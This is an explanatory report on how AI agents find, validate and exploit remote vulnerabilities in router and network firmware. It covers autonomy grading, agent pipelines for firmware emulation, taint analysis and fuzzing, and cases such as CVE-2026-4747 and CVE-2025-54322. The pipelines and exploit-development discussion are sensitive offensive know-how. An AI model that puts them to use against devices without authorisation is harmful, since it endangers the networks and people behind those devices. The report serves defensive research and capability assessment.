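# AI discovery of remotely exploitable flaws in network hardware, and its spread to open models

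## What counts as a remote flaw in network hardware, and as finding it autonomously

Network hardware carries and controls the traffic between computers. A router passes data from one network to another, and a firewall decides which traffic may cross. A gateway joins two networks, and a VPN gateway lets people outside an organisation connect to its internal network over an encrypted link. These devices run software, and some mistakes in that software let a stranger take over the device just by sending it data. Specialists have long searched for such flaws with automated tools, and systems built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, now search for them too. Can such a system find one of these flaws in a router or firewall without human help, and how soon can a model that anyone may download do the same? The answers depend a good deal on the meanings of "remote flaw"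 and "without human help", which people use loosely.

### What runs on a router, and why an attacker wants it

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls routers, firewalls, switches, wireless access points and similar equipment "edge devices". According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*, they all route traffic and provide privileged access. Their firmware, the software stored on the device, is hard to analyse because manufacturers usually ship it as a compiled image without source code.

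OpenWrt (2026), an open-source project whose Linux-based system replaces the factory firmware on many wireless routers, is an exception. The notes for its 1 July security release give a fair picture of what a router runs. The release updated the Linux kernel, the OpenSSL encryption library, a server for encrypted remote logins, a web server, the browser-based administration pages, and the service that assigns network addresses to phones and laptops. It included fixes for 15 separately numbered OpenSSL flaws. OpenSSL and the Linux kernel also run on many other machines. A flaw in a shared component is present in every product that ships the same version, and each manufacturer has to release its own update.

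Whoever controls a router sits between the machines behind it and the internet. In a fact sheet on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), US agencies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre say that state attackers get into networks, stay there and reach sensitive data through edge devices that manufacturers no longer support.

### Degrees of "remote"

A flaw is remotely exploitable if an attacker who can only send traffic to the device can use it. Such flaws vary widely in severity, and the security industry numbers and scores them to tell them apart. A CVE number identifies one specific vulnerability, as the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines it, and partner organisations around the world assign the numbers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on a short description of the flaw. PentesterLab's *Security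 Glossary* lists "High" as starting at 7.0 and "Critical" at 9.0.

Part of that description is the attacker's position. In the definitions that Google Cloud reproduces, "network" means that the possible attackers may include the entire internet, while "adjacent" limits them to a logically neighbouring network, such as the same Wi-Fi. OpenWrt used both labels for CVE-2026-53921, one of the Critical flaws it fixed in its July release. The flaw is a memory overflow in the address service that an attacker can trigger without a password. OpenWrt described the attacker as "network-adjacent" in its release notes, but set the position to "network" in its advisory and scored the flaw 9.8. The Hacker News (2026) noticed the mismatch and found no explanation in either document. In the CVSS 3.1 formula, changing the position from "network" to "adjacent" lowers a typical 9.8 to 8.8, from Critical to High.

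A comparable memory flaw in another address program scored only 5.3. Tenable's *CVE-2026-56114* (2026) lists it as open to attackers on the same link. The attacker's position explains only part of the gap, because the scorers also assumed a harder attack that could only stop the software from working.

NIST, the US standards agency that runs the national vulnerability database, used to add its own severity score to every CVE. Since 15 April it no longer routinely does so when the organisation that issued the CVE has already scored it, because submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). A count of "critical" router flaws therefore largely reflects the issuers' own ratings. The score usually given is also only a base score, which leaves out the current threat and the circumstances of a particular network. Version 4 of the scoring system has separate names for scores that include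 them (Rapid7, 2023).

Whether an attacker needs to log in matters as much as their position on the network. Someone with no account on the device can exploit a pre-authentication flaw, but many of the flaws in OpenWrt's administration pages require a logged-in user, who can then use limited rights to run commands as root, the account that controls everything. Some flaws fall in between, such as CVE-2026-62948. According to the vector in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-62948* (2026), the attacker needs no login, but the flaw scored 9.6 even though somebody else has to act, in this case an administrator who opens a status page.

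A flaw labeled "pre-authentication" may also depend on other conditions. After an AI-assisted audit, the security firm Hacker House reported three pre-authentication paths to compromising OpenWrt devices. According to The Hacker News, one path worked without a login only if the administrator had installed an optional application and deliberately opened a command to the public. Another took effect only when an administrator viewed a certain page. OpenWrt described the third more narrowly, as a flaw that let an outsider read files.

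Flaws also differ in their effect. A crash cuts off everyone behind the router until it restarts. Remote code execution, where the device runs the attacker's commands, is far worse. Memory flaws can cause either, and on routers they tend towards the worse outcome. OpenWrt's address service runs as root, and according to OpenWrt's advisory, embedded hardware commonly lacks two standard defences against memory corruption. The worst flaws allow code execution before login, from anywhere on the internet, on default settings. OpenWrt's overflow is rated Critical but falls outside this class because OpenWrt describes the attacker as "adjacent".

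### Four things that "found a vulnerability" can mean

An AI system said to have "found a vulnerability" in a router may only have flagged suspicious code, which is easy to do and often wrong. In the Hacker House audit, a model went over OpenWrt's code repeatedly to produce a broad pool of candidates, many of them false, and a more precise model filtered them. Researchers then confirmed the remaining candidates by hand and, where practical, on a running system.

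Proving a flaw also requires a proof of vulnerability, which is an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. An exploit goes further and uses the flaw to take control of the target. Getting from a proof to an exploit can take considerable work on network hardware, because processors and memory layouts may differ between device models. To attack a live device, an attacker must also find a router that is reachable, unpatched and configured so that the exploit works.

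CVE-2026-53921 illustrates the differences. OpenWrt's advisory includes public proof code, but Field Effect's *Critical OpenWrt DHCPv6 flaw* cautioned that nobody had yet publicly confirmed that the attack works consistently across hardware and configurations. As of 28 July, The Hacker News had found no report of real attacks in OpenWrt's materials or in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, though absence from the catalogue does not rule them out. By then the flaw was no longer a zero-day, which is a flaw the vendor does not know about and so has not fixed. It was an N-day, a flaw that is public and has a fix but is still usable on routers whose owners have not installed the update.

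### A scale for autonomy

None of this shows how much of the work the AI did. In November, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scheme for grading that. The title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of paper that organizes existing results. The researchers work at NIST, the Université Grenoble Alpes and the University of Maryland, and their preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

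Lbath and colleagues base their scheme on the scale for self-driving cars, which defines each level by what the human driver still has to do. They grade four tasks separately: discovering vulnerabilities, validating them, patching them and checking the patches. Discovery means reporting weaknesses that turn out to be real, without being pointed to a candidate. Validation means confirming or rejecting a candidate from any source and, if it is real, producing a proof. They grade each result on four scales.

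| Scale | Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A0 | The system contributes nothing to the task |
| | A1 | It advises a human, who performs every action |
| | A2 | It carries out specific steps that a human sets |
| | A3 | It plans and runs the whole task, but a human prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck |
| | A4 | It completes the task on a given target without human intervention |
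| | A5 | It also chooses its own targets, works across many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures |
| Correctness | C0 | Most results do not hold up |
| | C1 | Most results hold up, but each still needs a check |
| | C2 | Results hold up as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time where nobody has published an expert rate |
| | C3 | Expert correctness on code that experts and automated testing tools had examined for years |
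| Access | T1 | Only the organisation that built the system can use it |
| | T2 | Selected partners can use it, or customers who go through a sales contact |
| | T3 | Anyone can sign up |
| | T4 | Open-weight: anyone can download, run and modify the model |
| Evidence | E1 | The builder's own report |
| | E2 | A report with checkable details, such as named targets, advisories or logs |
| | E3 | Confirmation by an independent party |

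"Autonomous" in the ordinary sense begins at A4. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the grade, because someone has to find out whether they were right. An autonomy level counts only from C1 upward, so a system that runs unaided but produces mostly worthless results gets no credit for autonomy.

Correctness here means precision, the share of delivered results that hold up. Lbath and colleagues chose it because people can check what a system reports, whereas nobody knows how many flaws it missed in real software. The reason is sensible, but an agent that reports two real flaws in a router and overlooks fifty others still gets a perfect score. The missed flaws hardly matter to an attacker, who may need only one good flaw, but a manufacturer learns very little from the score about whether any flaws remain in its product.

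Unlike the previous section, Lbath and colleagues' validation grade does not separate a crash from a takeover, because it counts a working exploit as one form of proof. Their scheme does not cover what an attacker does afterwards, such as breaking into a live system.

### How far to trust the grades

AI agents running Anthropic's Claude models did much of the scoring, and some of the evidence concerned Anthropic's own systems. Lbath and colleagues gathered 53,057 sources, and agents read in full the 1,100 that seemed most likely to affect the results. Each grade needed a supporting quotation, and a script confirmed that 99.6% of the quotations appeared word for word in their sources. This check catches invented quotations but doesn't show whether a real one justifies the grade. Two runs scored each of the 16 combinations of task and access tier, and they agreed in 83% of comparisons on whether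 a system had reached a level.

Two of the authors then checked the work by hand. They first graded the 16 most recent combinations themselves and matched the agents' autonomy level in only 10 (63%). After that, they wrote down their scoring preferences, had the agents regrade everything under those rules, and reviewed every entry against its sources. This time they agreed with the agents on the highest level in 15 of the 16 combinations (94%) and on the level of 107 of the 119 entries they kept (90%).

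The second pair of figures is probably a little too high, because the authors had supplied the rules in between and were now reviewing existing grades, which makes agreement easier than grading from scratch. Still, the two authors agreed with each other on only 88% of the entries that both rated, so some of the disagreement comes from the scale itself. Where the authors and the agents differed on an entry that had both an autonomy and a correctness grade, they were never more than one step apart on either scale. However, the single step from A3 to A4 separates an agent that needed help from one that did not.

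### One headline, several grades

In a hypothetical case, a security company announces that AI has found a flaw that lets outsiders take over a popular home router without logging in.

In one possible version, a researcher unpacks the firmware, picks the web server as the target, cuts out forty pieces of code that handle incoming data, and asks a model the same question about each. The model marks three as unsafe, and the researcher confirms two of them by testing. This is A2 because the researcher planned everything and the model carried out set steps.

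Suppose instead that the researcher gives an agent the firmware image and leaves it to work alone overnight. By morning the agent has unpacked the image, chosen the web server as its target, run a copy of that server on an ordinary computer, found the same two flaws and written an input for each that crashes the copy. The researcher then confirms both flaws on a real router. This is A4, although the company could issue exactly the same announcement.

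Small changes to this example would change the grade. If the copy of the server had failed to start at midnight and the researcher had logged in to repair it, the agent would drop to A3. If the agent had spent weeks on dozens of router models and picked this one itself, it would be at A5. If it had left twenty reports, of which two were real, its correctness would be C0 and the A4 would not count. If the researcher had mentioned which code looked doubtful, the agent would have validated a flaw rather than discovered one.

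Access can mislead in the same way. The model may be free to download while the harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and checks on the results, is available only through the company's sales staff. Lbath and colleagues grade the two together, so the result is T2 even if the press credits an open model. The result is E1 if it is supported only by a blog post, E2 if there is a published advisory with a CVE number, and E3 if the router's manufacturer confirms it.

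Two flaws are also a small sample, which under the scheme's rules can set a level only if other evidence supports it. Lbath and colleagues therefore placed one firmware-analysis agent from November 2025 at A4 among systems open to the public, where other results supported that level, but at only A3 among open-weight systems.

None of the four scales measures how dangerous the flaw is. In the overnight version, the agent's inputs only crashed the web server, but the company announced a takeover of the device. The agent would still get an A4 even if the crash worked only from inside the owner's house.

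## How an AI agent gets from a firmware image to a proven remote flaw

The overnight agent in the router example unpacked a firmware image, chose a program to attack, ran a copy of it and made the copy crash. Real systems go through much the same stages. A language model picks an action, such as listing files or running a test, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before picking the next action. Most of the tools are older than language models, but the model now decides which tool to run next and what the output means, which used to take a trained analyst.

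### From the image to readable code

The work usually starts with the update file that a manufacturer offers for download. The agent unpacks this file into the folders, programs and settings that end up on the device. It cannot proceed if the manufacturer encrypts the file or does not publish it. Claroty, an industrial security company, expects these two obstacles to help defenders only for a while. Public files can also fail to process. *FirmPilot* (Shen, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that 1,675 of the 10,033 public firmware images put through an automated system, about one in six, failed during extraction or registration.

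An unpacked image is large. *LLMs as Firmware Experts* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 49 images, which contained about 1,300 files each on average. To narrow the search, the agent has to work out which programs receive data from the network and which open-source components they contain.

*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) bases its firmware research on this stage. An agent first identified the open-source projects inside a firmware image. It then checked whether known flaws in those projects were still present, since manufacturers often ship old copies that lack later fixes. The agent also searched the projects' public source code for new flaws, which partly makes up for not having the firmware's source code. Finally, it had to confirm that the device uses the affected code, since a mistake here means reporting a flaw in code that never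 runs.

The list of places to search may also be incomplete. According to *PANGOLIN*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper, devices whose web services mix several programming languages have many interfaces that never appear on the pages an owner sees. Its system uses a language model to find these hidden interfaces by analysing how the device sorts incoming requests.

The programs are still in machine code, so a decompiler translates them into code resembling C. It has to guess at much of what the manufacturer's compiler discarded, including function names and data types. Bajaj and colleagues found that models searched Windows drivers poorly without this translation, and that better type information greatly reduced false alarms. They also had a model give the variables and functions meaningful names before the search.

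A decompiler can also hide a flaw. In *FirmAgent*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the decompiler left out the step that put a user's input into a system command, so the decompiled code didn't show the dangerous connection between the two. They had a language model repair such gaps before the search. An agent can sometimes manage without a decompiler. Bajaj and colleagues once forgot to start theirs, and the agent instead used a simpler tool that lists the raw instructions. It still found problems in an Apple driver.

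Claroty timed these early stages on one device. Its researchers had examined a Zenitel video intercom by hand, which took several hours and led to five published vulnerabilities. They then gave the product's update file to Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. The model unpacked the file within a minute and found the program behind the web service thirty seconds later. That program was compressed, so the model installed the missing decompression tool. After three and a half minutes it had the program open in a decompiler, and after six and a half it was compiling a report.

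The comparison slightly favours the model. Claroty's researchers had connected it to the decompiler, written detailed instructions on how to analyse such programs, and told it to begin with the web service, which they knew was the most exposed part. The model's ten minutes exclude the time they spent on this. Zenitel had already fixed most of the flaws in the model's report. Short descriptions of those flaws had been public, but according to Claroty the technical details never had, so the model probably didn't just recall the flaws. Claroty does not describe testing the findings on an intercom. Exploiting the example it shows requires a login, whereas its advisories for flaws of that type describe attackers without one.

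### Tracing data from the network to a dangerous operation

Suppose a router's administration page lets the owner type in the name of a time server. The web program inserts the name into a command that the operating system runs. If the program doesn't check the name, an attacker can enter their own command and the router will run it, a flaw called command injection. If the program instead copies the name into a memory buffer that is too small, the extra characters overwrite the memory after it, which is a buffer overflow.

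Taint analysis marks all data from outside as tainted, follows it through the code, and raises an alert when it reaches a dangerous operation without a sufficient check. Analysts call the point where the data enters the "source" and the dangerous operation the "sink". The analysis needs readable code, and each alert includes a path from a source to a sink.

Conventional tools do this with fixed rules, which often misidentify sources. When Ji and colleagues ran HermeScan, the most accurate existing tool for identifying sources, on six router images, only 22% of the functions it labelled as sources accepted outside data. Such tools can also lose track of data when a program picks its next function from a table while it runs. They also misjudge checks on input. A program that accepts only digits is safe from command injection, but a tool that doesn't recognise the check will still raise an alert.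 A language model can often tell what a check is for by reading it.

Long paths are hard for a model to follow. A single path may lead through a folder, a script, a settings file and several functions of a compiled program, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Zhang and colleagues saw single agents lose track of where the tainted data had come from before they reached the end of the path.

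The FirmHive system avoids this by dividing the work among a tree of agents. The first agent looks at the top-level folders and creates an agent for each one worth a closer look. These create agents for individual files, and a file agent can create others to follow data from function to function inside a program. Every new agent starts with an empty context and a narrow task, and reports only to the agent that created it. Agents on different branches therefore can't report to each other directly, so those that examine files also record their findings in a shared store. An agent that finds an overflow in a library can then learn from the store that another program passes outside data to that library.

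The shape of the tree of agents is not fixed in advance. In a full search for vulnerabilities, half the firmware images each led to 248 or more agents. The average image took 2.3 hours and 17.4 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

Zhang and colleagues ran FirmHive with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, on images from Netgear, D-Link, TP-Link and Tenda. FirmHive produced 1,802 alerts they call high-confidence, or about 37 per image. A single agent with the same model and tools produced about one per image. The conventional taint-analysis tools Mango and SaTC produced 1,109 and 644 alerts in total.

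Much of FirmHive's lead over Mango comes from searching more kinds of files and for more types of flaw. It raised 404 alerts in scripts, web pages and other files that are not compiled programs, and 192 for types of flaw that Mango does not cover. For command injection and buffer overflows in compiled programs, which both tools look for, FirmHive raised 1,206 alerts and Mango raised 1,109.

The difference in precision is larger. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 of FirmHive's alerts by hand and confirmed 142, or 71%, compared with 47.9% for Mango. If the sample is representative, FirmHive found about 1,280 real flaws and Mango about 530. However, the published figures list 142 alerts as real and 42 as false, which leaves 16 of the 200 unexplained. Without those 16, the precision would be 77%. Of 100 alerts that FirmHive had dismissed, 26 turned out to be real flaws.

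Zhang and colleagues judged whether the alerts were real by examining the firmware and do not report any tests on devices. They also counted a flaw even if the attacker had to be on the owner's Wi-Fi with a valid login, so the 1,802 alerts do not represent 1,802 ways into a router from the internet. A precision of 71% corresponds to C1 on Lbath and colleagues' scale.

The results depended little on the model. On a subset of ten images, FirmHive's precision was between 68.5% and 73% with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. Among models of roughly this strength, the harness seems to have mattered more than the choice of model. Repeated runs also produced similar alerts, with about three quarters of the distinct alerts from two runs of the vulnerability search typically appearing in both.

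### Running the firmware without the device

An alert that comes from reading code is only a suspicion, which researchers can check by running the program. Buying every router would be slow and expensive, so they use emulation, in which software on an ordinary computer imitates the device's processor and hardware. They load the unpacked firmware into the emulator, which should produce a running copy that answers network requests.

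An AI agent often fails to get from a firmware image to a proven remote flaw. Router software needs stored settings, particular names for its network connections and other programs already running. If one of these is missing, the web server may not start, or it may start at an address that nothing can reach.

Shen and colleagues built FirmPilot to fill in what is missing. One of its agents searches the web for information about the device, and another plans the repairs. Three more correct the startup files, supply the missing settings and rebuild the network connection. After each round of repairs, the system restarts the firmware and tests whether it responds. Each image gets up to three rounds and 40 minutes. For one ASUS router, FirmPilot reconstructed 198 settings before the web server started.

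FirmPilot got a web service to respond on 52.4% of the 10,033 images, compared with 25.5% for FirmAE, an established tool that follows fixed templates. Most of the failures after extraction happened while the firmware was running (2,604 images), and another 498 were due to the processor type. Whether an agent can test a router depends heavily on the manufacturer. FirmPilot reached a web service on about 70% of the images from ASUS and TP-Link, but on only 30% from D-Link and 13% from AVM.

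Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, did much worse. Shen and colleagues gave it the same images, basic tools and time, but it got a web service running on only 5.4% of the images and used about 291 times as many tokens as FirmPilot. They state that all the agents ran on the same small model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The result is therefore good evidence for FirmPilot's specialised harness, but weak evidence of how Claude Code would do with a stronger model.

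A response also doesn't prove that the copy behaves like the real device, since even a login page or a redirect counted as a response. To test whether the copies could do more than return such a page, Shen and colleagues ran a public collection of checks for old router flaws against them. They confirmed 193 of the findings by hand. Of these, 30 were known vulnerabilities and 163 concerned logins, such as default passwords that still worked.

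Once a program is running, a fuzzer can test it by sending it large numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes or other odd behaviour. Fuzzing's great advantage is that it finds a crash and the input that proves it at the same time. But not every crash comes from a flaw in the firmware. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the fuzzing tool Greenhouse caused 20 crashes, but only 8 were due to real vulnerabilities. Most of the others came from memory limits or imperfect emulation.

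Fuzzing's bigger weakness is that it doesn't get very far into a program. For example, a flaw may be reachable only when the router is in a certain operating mode, which random changes to the input will not switch on. On six router images, Ji and colleagues' fuzzer reached about 90% of the sources but only 25% of the sinks. Devices built around microcontrollers, which are small chips with their own processor and memory, are even harder to fuzz. In *Fuzzing techniques for automated vulnerability detection in IoT firmware*, Feng (2026) attributes this to the firmware's close dependence on specialised hardware, which makes testing slow, inaccurate and inefficient.

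### Combining fuzzing with taint analysis

FirmAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, combines fuzzing, which is good at finding where data enters a program, with taint analysis, which is good at following it from there. The system first examines the web program for the addresses it responds to, the names of the parameters it accepts, and dangerous operations. It uses these to fuzz a running copy, labelling each input, and records a source wherever labelled data appears in memory. It also records which function the program calls each time it calls one through a table, which fills gaps that conventional tools can't.

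A language model, DeepSeek-R1, then follows the data from each source to a sink and notes the conditions an input must meet to get there. A second agent takes an input that the fuzzer has already used to reach the source and changes its values to meet those conditions. The result is a proof of vulnerability that fuzzing alone would probably have missed.

Ji and colleagues tested FirmAgent on 14 firmware images from seven manufacturers, fuzzing each for one hour. Of its 200 alerts, 182 (91%) were real flaws. They classed 140 of these as previously unknown, and 17 had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. HermeScan found 71 real flaws in the same images, and 33% of its alerts were real. None of the other tools found more than 13.

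Much of this result depended on the model. When the researchers kept the sources from fuzzing but used HermeScan instead of the model to trace the data, the number of real flaws found fell from 182 to 71. When they skipped repairing the decompiled code and the final check of the alerts, false alarms rose from 18 to 60. All 18 false alarms from the complete system concerned buffer overflows, where the model had misjudged whether the data would fit into the available space.

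FirmAgent's proofs are stronger evidence than FirmHive's alerts because Ji and colleagues tried them on real devices. Of the 182 proofs, 167 worked unchanged and the other 15 worked after small manual corrections. Most of the corrections involved command injection. Some routers block certain characters in the input, and getting past an incomplete filter took knowledge that the model did not reliably have.

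The researchers picked 14 images that would run in emulation, so the sample is not random. They acknowledge that their emulator has a low success rate, especially with newer firmware versions. One of the images is for the Linksys WRT54G, a router from the 2000s. FirmAgent also examines only one program at a time, so it can miss a flaw that involves several. The researchers do not say how many of the 182 flaws an attacker could use without logging in.

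Before fuzzing begins, a person has to use the emulated router's web interface to record sample traffic. The system then runs by itself, and its developers describe it as fully automated. On Lbath and colleagues' scale, a system that needs a human to prepare each target reaches A3 at most.

### When a proof needs a person

Some suspected flaws cannot be tested on an ordinary computer. Bajaj and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on small firmware images from real embedded products, which they do not name because the manufacturers are still dealing with the flaws. They asked the agent to plan its own tests and let it request help.

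The agent asked people to run commands, install tools and buy a device that records Bluetooth traffic, and it recommended particular brands and models. Someone then had to operate the hardware so that the agent could load software onto it. An agent that can only work through a computer needs a person for such steps.

People also had to insist that findings be tested. In one firmware image, the agent found blank encryption keys and reported a vulnerability in the Bluetooth connection. When the researchers demanded validation, recorded traffic showed that the connection was not encrypted and that the device never used the code in question. The agent withdrew its finding only after this check.

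The agents also ran short of context, because forming and testing a suspicion takes many rounds. They kept notes, but these were sometimes outdated or inconsistent. Bajaj and colleagues had more success with specialised agents, such as one for Bluetooth and another for satellite navigation, each handling only part of the firmware. FirmHive similarly divides the work, but by files and functions rather than by subject. Simply asking an agent to point out vulnerabilities in the firmware worked much less well and often produced guesses that nobody could confirm.

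The study doesn't report how many firmware flaws were found or what share of the reported flaws were real, so it shows how the work went but not how often it succeeded. The products also seem to have been Bluetooth and navigation devices rather than routers. A typical router flaw, in a web page, needs less equipment to test.

An agent can do much more of a test when the test needs only software. An agent used by Bajaj and colleagues flagged a possible memory flaw in Apple's operating system that an attacker could trigger remotely through a complicated network protocol. To prove it, the agent needed a program at the other end of the connection that would behave in unusual ways, which existing software could not easily do. The agent wrote its own program and confirmed the flaw, which was more than ten years old.

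A proof that runs can still be misleading. In the same study, agents reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications after testing each flaw on a local copy. A second round of automated sorting removed half of the reports, but the researchers still found many false alarms among the rest. Some of these flaws existed only in the test set-up, and others were reported because the agents had misunderstood who was allowed to see which data. Testing on an emulated router carries a similar risk because some of its settings are guesses.

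### From a proof to an exploit

The work needed to turn a proof into an exploit depends on the type of flaw. A proof of command injection already makes the device run a command, so an attacker has little left to do. For a memory flaw, the proof may only crash the program. To take control, the attacker has to choose exactly what gets overwritten so that the program runs the attacker's instructions instead of stopping.

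Modern systems have defences against this. A program can keep a secret value, called a stack canary, next to the data an overflow would damage, and stop if the value has changed. Address randomisation loads code at a different place in memory each time, so the attacker does not know where to direct the program.

Bajaj and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to help find a memory flaw in the Linux kernel. The agent worked out the cause and wrote a proof within several hours without manual effort, but then spent two days trying and failing to get past one of the kernel's protections. After a human expert found a way round it by using an unrelated part of the kernel, the agent completed most of the remaining work. The exploit won $10,000 from a Google reward programme. The researchers thought the agent struggled because it had to try known techniques until they failed, whereas an expert could have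 ruled many of them out beforehand. They concluded that complex flaws in a well-defended kernel still require human expertise at critical points.

That conclusion may not hold for stronger models. In *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic reported a test in which models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox 147 browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first released only to a closed group of companies, produced 181 working exploits. The flaws were already known, so the test measured only how well the models could write exploits. Opus 4.6 was evidently far better at finding memory flaws than at exploiting them, and Mythos Preview closed much of that gap. The figures are Anthropic's own, and "several hundred" is too vague to give an exact success rate.

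The best-known case involving a remote flaw is CVE-2026-4747 in FreeBSD, a server operating system that some firewall products also use. An attacker who exploits it can run commands as root over the network. Two separate achievements involving this flaw are easy to confuse.

Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote an exploit for it with no human involvement after the initial request to look for a vulnerability. This would be A4 on Lbath and colleagues' scale for discovery. The flaw is real, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of how little help the model had.

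The security company Calif later used Claude to write its own exploit, which it described in *MAD Bugs* (2026). The flaw was already public by then, so Claude did not have to discover it. Calif's people chose the flaw and gave Claude its instructions. The work took about eight hours, and Claude was working for about four of them. Bajaj and colleagues refer to this as an LLM exploiting FreeBSD autonomously, which is fair for much of the technical work. The case shows how little time defenders may have once a flaw is public, but not whether a model can find such a flaw unaided.

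FreeBSD was also a comparatively easy target. Bajaj and colleagues point out that its kernel comes without stack canaries and does not randomise addresses by default, so an attacker with a working memory flaw needs little else. Many routers are similarly exposed, because embedded hardware often lacks standard memory defences, as OpenWrt warned. A browser, by contrast, runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with very few rights, so an attacker who takes over that process often needs a second flaw to control the computer. A model that fails against Firefox may therefore still succeed against a router.

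Differences between router models slow attackers down, since a memory exploit that works on one model may only crash the next. A crash is also the usual proof that a buffer overflow is real. Ji and colleagues proved 137 buffer overflows among FirmAgent's 182 flaws, but they did not test how many would have given an attacker control. The other 45 were command injections, which generally let an attacker run commands on the device.

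## What AI systems have found in routers and other network equipment

FirmAgent found real flaws in routers, but only after a person had prepared each device. Several security companies claim to have gone further, or have tried general-purpose models on the software inside network devices. Their cases vary widely in how much people helped, whether an outsider could exploit the flaw, and whether anyone else has checked the findings.

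### A router flaw that agents reportedly found alone

In December 2025, the security company pwn.ai announced that its AI agents had found a flaw in network devices made by XSpeeder, a Chinese manufacturer. The flaw, CVE-2025-54322, lets an attacker who can reach one of these devices run commands on it as root without a password. It is in SXZOS, the firmware of XSpeeder's routers, smart TV controllers and SD-WAN appliances (which connect a company's branch offices over the internet).

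According to Red Hot Cyber's *Xspeeder Devices Hit by AI-Discovered Zero-Day Vulnerability CVE-2025-54322* (2025), pwn.ai gave its agents only a basic instruction to emulate the device and gain control of it. The agents got the firmware running, identified which parts an outsider could reach, designed a way in and notified the researchers. If this account is accurate, people did little more than choose the target, and the result rates A4 for both discovery and validation. The emulation alone would be difficult, since the specialised FirmPilot got a web service running on only about half of its images.

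The flaw was convenient to prove because it makes the device run code that the attacker sends. As with command injection, a proof is nearly a working exploit. eSecurity Planet's *Zero-Day RCE Exposes 70,000+ XSpeeder Devices Worldwide* notes that the web application also uses Django, a toolkit for the Python language. Python programs often ship in readable form, so the agents may have had something close to source code.

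The flaw looks well confirmed on paper. *CVE-2025-54322 (GCVE-0-2025-54322)* (2025), a record published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists severity scores of 10.0 from MITRE, the US non-profit that issued the CVE number, and 9.8 from NIST. The scores differ because only MITRE assumed that an attack would affect more than the vulnerable component. CISA added that a proof of concept exists and that attackers could automate the attack and gain total control.

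However, all of this goes back to pwn.ai. NIST's entry cites only pwn.ai's own post and XSpeeder's home page, and CISA cites the same post. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-54322* (2025) comes closest to independent confirmation, as it lists a third party's proof as working. That is evidence that the flaw exists, but not of how pwn.ai found it, since the third party presumably started from the published details.

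In Hackread's *Critical 0day flaw Exposes 70k XSpeeder Devices as Vendor Ignores Alert*, pwn.ai says that it tried to reach XSpeeder for more than seven months and never got an answer. MITRE reserved the CVE number on 20 July 2025, five months before publication, which supports the claim of a long wait. The date also suggests that the agents ran on models from mid-2025 or earlier, although the published accounts do not name any.

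The number of exposed devices is uncertain. Wombatech's *CVE-2025-54322 (ZERODAY)* (2025), an entry for pwn.ai's announcement, gives the figure as more than 70,000 in its headline but more than 30,000 in its summary.

A bigger gap is that there are no figures for how many devices pwn.ai's agents tried or how many of their reports were wrong. According to Hackread, the tool has found nearly 20 other major vulnerabilities, which would be extraordinary from 25 devices but a success rate of about 1% from 2,000. Nobody can grade the tool's correctness without these figures, so the claim's A4 grade is only nominal. Its evidence is graded E2 because it includes a product name and a CVE number. The tool is proprietary, so its access tier is T1 or T2.

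### One new flaw in forty attempts

In April 2026, the security company Forescout published a less spectacular but much better documented case involving OpenNDS. Routers, gateways and access points use this open-source program to show a login or welcome page to people joining a Wi-Fi network.

The study is better known for showing how much AI models had improved in a year. In 2025, 55% of the models that Forescout tested failed at basic vulnerability research, and 93% failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, every model completed the research tasks and half wrote a working exploit without help.

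There was real progress, but these figures exaggerate it. Forescout tested 50 models in 2025, including some that criminals advertise on underground forums. In 2026 it tested only eight, chosen from successors to the best performers of 2025 and from models that had done well elsewhere. (Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly reports 50 for 2026.) Forescout also replaced chat sessions, in which a researcher carried out the model's suggestions, with agents that could run commands themselves. The "half" in 2026 was four models, and only two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5, also solved the harder of the two exploit tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex refused both tasks.

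The tasks were exercises in which a model had to spot one flaw in a short piece of code or exploit a small program from an online hacking game. Both kinds of exercise came from public collections, so they may have been in the models' training data.

For a more realistic test, Forescout took an old version of OpenNDS in which its staff had found several flaws by hand. It removed some of the functions with easier flaws so that the agents would not stop at those. It then asked each of the eight models five times to find a critical flaw that allowed remote code execution.

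Only 5 of the 40 runs succeeded. In 28 runs the model reported a flaw that did not exist or that nobody could exploit as described, and in the other 7 it wrongly concluded there was nothing to find. Opus 4.6 succeeded three times, and Gemini 3 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded once each. Kimi K2.5, which had solved both exploit exercises, raised false alarms in all five of its runs. A model's ability to exploit an obvious flaw in a small program is evidently a poor guide to how well it will search a real project.

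Four of the five successes were rediscoveries of the same overflow, which Forescout had reported in 2023. The models all placed it in the heap, one region of a program's memory, but Forescout's own analysis had placed it in the stack, a different region. The public description of the flaw mentions the heap, which Forescout thinks may explain the mismatch. If so, the models may have partly recalled the flaw from their training data instead of finding it.

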